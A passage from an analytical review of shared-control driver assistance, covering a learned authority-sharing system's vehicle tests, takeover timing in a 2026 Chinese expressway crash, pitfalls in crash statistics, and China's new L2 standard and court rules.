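subject to a fixed minimum. Here s₁ rises from 0 to 1 as the driver's action improves, and s₂ does the same as the car gets further from an unavoidable crash. If both are 0.5, the system has a quarter of the control, and if both are 0.2, it has 64%. A driver who is already making the right escape keeps most of the control even near the obstacle. This is an advantage over He and colleagues' motorway rule, under which a driver who brakes correctly for an unmodelled hazard can lose authority.

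Zhao and colleagues trained the system on more than 300 avoidance attempts by four drivers, whom they do not describe as experts. Attempts that ended in a collision supplied 35% of the samples. The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes is easier to learn with examples from both sides, so recordings of experts who never crashed would be less useful for this purpose.

In the first vehicle test, the car travelled 4.5 m further in 6 s with the new system than with a comparison system based on a risk potential, and it turned more smoothly. The comparison was not entirely even, because a real driver steered with the new system, while the comparison system received driver inputs looked up from those runs, so no driver was reacting to what it did.

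The second test began when V had already reached −1, which meant that a crash was almost inevitable. With the comparison system, one of the two drivers lightly scraped the obstacle and the other avoided it. Neither driver hit anything with the new system. Conflict, measured as the gap between the driver's steering and the system's, was slightly larger with the new system for one driver (54.6% against 51.8%) and smaller for the other (43.9% against 48.4%).

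In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, 6.6% of attempts failed when the simulated driver responded poorly, which does not support their claim that the constraint guarantees safety. The system learns its boundary from data, so the boundary is only approximate. The vehicle tests show that the method is fast enough to run in a car, since the slowest calculation took 8.79 ms and the limit was 10 ms.

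### Systems on sale

Toyota's Proactive Driving Assist has a similar purpose to the instructors' way of passing a parked van. While the driver is driving, it gently brakes and steers around hazards such as pedestrians and cyclists, before emergency braking would act. Toyota employees worked on the experienced-driver project, and Raksincharoensak thanks them and Toyota's central research laboratory. Ideas from the project could easily have reached the product, but their involvement does not show that the product contains a model fitted to expert drivers, since engineers can also set a cautious speed by hand or calculate it.

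Some makers of supervised automation describe their systems as driving like an expert. In 爱范儿's *对话卓驭 CEO 沈劭劼* (2026), Shen Shaojie, who heads the Chinese supplier Zhuoyu, says that the company's latest model gives the feel of an experienced driver, easing off a little for a pedestrian at the roadside, slowing for standing water and taking care at intersections without traffic lights. The Japanese researchers wanted to learn habits like these from instructors, and engineers would struggle to write a rule for each one. However, Shen's phrase describes how the car behaves and doesn't give a standard for choosing whose driving to copy.

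Changan, a Chinese carmaker, trained its own supervised system on more than 20 million clips of real driving, according to 封面新闻's *长安朱华荣、赵非：辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶，技术成熟也不能模糊边界* (2026). That is far more data than the 28 expert runs past a parked vehicle that Inoue and colleagues used. But unless someone selects the drivers, more clips also bring in more average and poor driving. A carmaker with this much data could select drivers by their driving records.

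A system trained only on expert drivers would still not be expert shared control if the driver merely supervised it. When a supervising driver does act, their input usually replaces the system's instead of combining with it.

Shen expects Zhuoyu's next version to need a safety takeover about once every 100 km. Someone who drove 12,000 km a year with it would have to take over about 120 times, or once every three days. Shen also says the industry's average takeover rate fell by 90% in a year. After another improvement of that size, the same person would take over once a month. The car would be safer on most days, but the driver would have less practice and more reason to stop watching. With shared control, the driver steers or brakes throughout the journey, so they don't have to take over after an hour of watching.

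### When control comes back too late

In October 2026, a driver was using supervised automation at 120 km/h on the Shanghai–Kunming expressway when the system switched off about 10 m behind a lorry, and the car ran into it. In a report on the crash, *碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议*, 黄 (2026) writes that drivers had an average of 1.7 s between the system's warning and the collision, but needed an average of 2.3 s to recognise a warning and take over effectively. At 120 km/h, a car travels 20 m in the missing 0.6 s.

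The report attributes both figures to simulator tests by a team under Zhu Xichan, a former professor at Tongji University. It names no published study and gives neither the number of drivers nor the type of hazard. Researchers running a simulator usually decide when the warning comes, so the 1.7 s figure may reflect the scenarios they chose rather than how cars behave on the road. An average taken only from collisions also leaves out every warning that came early enough to prevent one.

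The 2.3 s is also an average that changes with the situation, because people react faster when the danger is more urgent. The same report cites research from a Tongji laboratory in which drivers following about 1.5 s behind another vehicle reacted in around 1.2 s, while those following more than 2.5 s behind took up to 3 s. Subtracting one average from the other therefore gives only a rough estimate of the shortfall.

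快科技's *司机依赖智驾跑高速 出车祸前竟被甩锅* (2026) calculates that the driver on the expressway had less than 0.3 s to react. That would be right if the lorry was stationary, but the time available depends on the closing speed. The table shows this for a 10 m gap and a car travelling at 120 km/h.

| Lorry's speed | Time to collision (TTC) | Braking needed with an instant reaction | Braking needed after 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
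| Stationary | 0.3 s | 56 m/s² | Already collided |
| 60 km/h | 0.6 s | 14 m/s² | Already collided |
| 80 km/h | 0.9 s | 6.2 m/s² | 28 m/s² |
| 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The crash damaged only the vehicles, which suggests that the lorry was moving. But even at 80 km/h, a driver with a quick reaction time of 0.7 s would have needed several times the braking that tyres can provide. The driver could have prevented the crash only by noticing the closing gap before the system switched off.

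*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) found that earlier takeover requests lead to safer responses, although a review by Liang concludes that results get worse again if the time allowed is unnecessarily long. Sensors also limit how early a warning can come. At 120 km/h, a warning 10 s before reaching a stationary vehicle requires the system to detect it 333 m away. An engineer quoted in the October report says that only the best laser scanners reach 300 m, and that their range drops to about 150 m at night or in extreme weather, which would allow a warning of at most 4.5 s at the same speed.

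Shared control does not rely on a single moment of transfer from car to driver. If the lorry was travelling at 80 km/h, a car that began braking gently, at 2 m/s², from 40 m behind would have matched its speed with about 9 m to spare. The driver could have added to this braking at any point. In the takeover experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where the car ahead braked almost at once, shared control gave drivers a larger average margin than a full handover.

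But a shared system with the same sensors might have missed the lorry too. Its advantage would then have been that the driver was already controlling the car, which would help less if the driver had learned to leave the braking to the system. An expert model could also keep the car at the following distance a skilled driver would choose, leaving more room if a warning came late or the system missed an object. Adaptive cruise control with a long following distance could do the same without expert data.

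Li Xiang, the head of the carmaker Li Auto, says that almost half of crashes involving driving assistance systems happen at the moment of takeover. This is not strong evidence for shared control, because a dangerous situation can cause both the takeover and the crash. The share would therefore be high even if handing over control did no harm in itself.

### What crash records can show

*智驾事故反复出现，暴露了什么* (肖, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in China that show what supervised systems still miss. In one, a man had stopped to rescue a driver from an overturned van when a car with its cruise function set to 110 km/h hit him at 106 km/h. The car's driver was looking at a phone. In the other, a car using supervised automation killed a man who was placing a warning triangle behind his broken-down vehicle. The court found that the system could not recognise and avoid stationary obstacles.

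Emergency braking might not have been enough. According to the same article, common versions can stop for a stationary object from at most 80 to 100 km/h. Above that speed, the car has to slow down before the emergency, which is what expert shared control is designed to do. However, the system can copy an instructor's response to an overturned van only if it detects the van, and it may not. Radar software filters out many stationary reflections so that the car does not brake for signs and bridges, and camera systems are trained on few examples of overturned vans.

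The article also cites a white paper from a Chinese automotive research centre, which reports that the number of crashes caused by over-reliance on assistance more than tripled between 2022 and 2025. This number is not adjusted for distance driven, so it could triple without any increase in risk per kilometre if people drove three times as far with the assistance on. It also has no comparison group of similar drivers without the systems. The article puts the share of new cars with supervised automation at 70.5% in 2026, so many people are exposed to such crashes.

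Even a crash rate per kilometre can be misleading. Suppose there are 10 crashes per 100 million km on motorways and 40 in towns, whether or not assistance is on. If 90% of assisted driving but only 30% of unassisted driving is on motorways, the overall rate is 13 with assistance and 31 without. The assistance appears to prevent more than half of all crashes, although it has no effect. A fair comparison would match the type of road, the weather, the driver and the age of the car.

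The accident figure Inoue cites for Subaru's EyeSight at least has a comparison group, but EyeSight is a package built around emergency braking, and people who buy safety equipment may already drive more carefully. Neither that figure nor the Chinese counts can show the effect of an expert model. Products differ in sensors, braking strength, warnings and driver monitoring as well as training data, and carmakers often change several of these at once.

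A carmaker could isolate the effect of expert data by equipping otherwise identical cars with two versions of the software that share control in the same way, one built from recordings of selected experts and the other from recordings of all drivers. If cars with the ordinary version had one crash per million km and the expert version reduced this by 20%, the carmaker would need about 350 crashes in the ordinary group and 280 in the expert group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12,000 km per car per year, that would take roughly 30,000 cars in each group for a year, which is feasible for a large manufacturer but far beyond a university with one instrumented car. Counting near-misses would take less time, provided the recorders captured them equally well in both groups.

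### Rules on driver assistance

China approved its first mandatory standard for supervised automation, GB 47955-2026, in June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. IT之家's *首个L2辅助驾驶强制性国标来了！这可不是闹着玩的* (2026) notes that carmakers advertise very different abilities for systems in the same class, L2. According to 肖, the standard requires these systems to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and then to reduce or disable the assistance under set conditions. The standard applies to the approval of new models, so the many cars already on the road are exempt.

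UN Regulation No. 171 sets requirements for driver control assistance systems, which help steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible.

Disabling the assistance makes sense when an inattentive driver is letting the car drive itself, but it would be a poor rule for a system that brakes early beside a parked van, because distracted drivers need that braking most. The Chinese standard covers combined steering and speed assistance, so it would probably not apply to a system that only brakes occasionally. It might apply to a version that also guided the steering continuously. Designers of that version would need a way to withdraw the steering assistance without losing the protective braking.

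Chinese courts hold the driver responsible when supervised automation is on. A guiding case that the Supreme People's Court published in February 2026 states that an assistance system cannot replace the person as the driver. 快科技 reports that rules the court issued in September also require judges to establish whether the system was active and whether it switched off at a reasonable time. With shared control there may be no switch-off to examine, because the driver and the system can both be braking or steering at impact. Investigators would need a recording of both inputs and of how the system combined them. The same recording would help researchers determine whether the expert model improved the driver's response or interfered with it.
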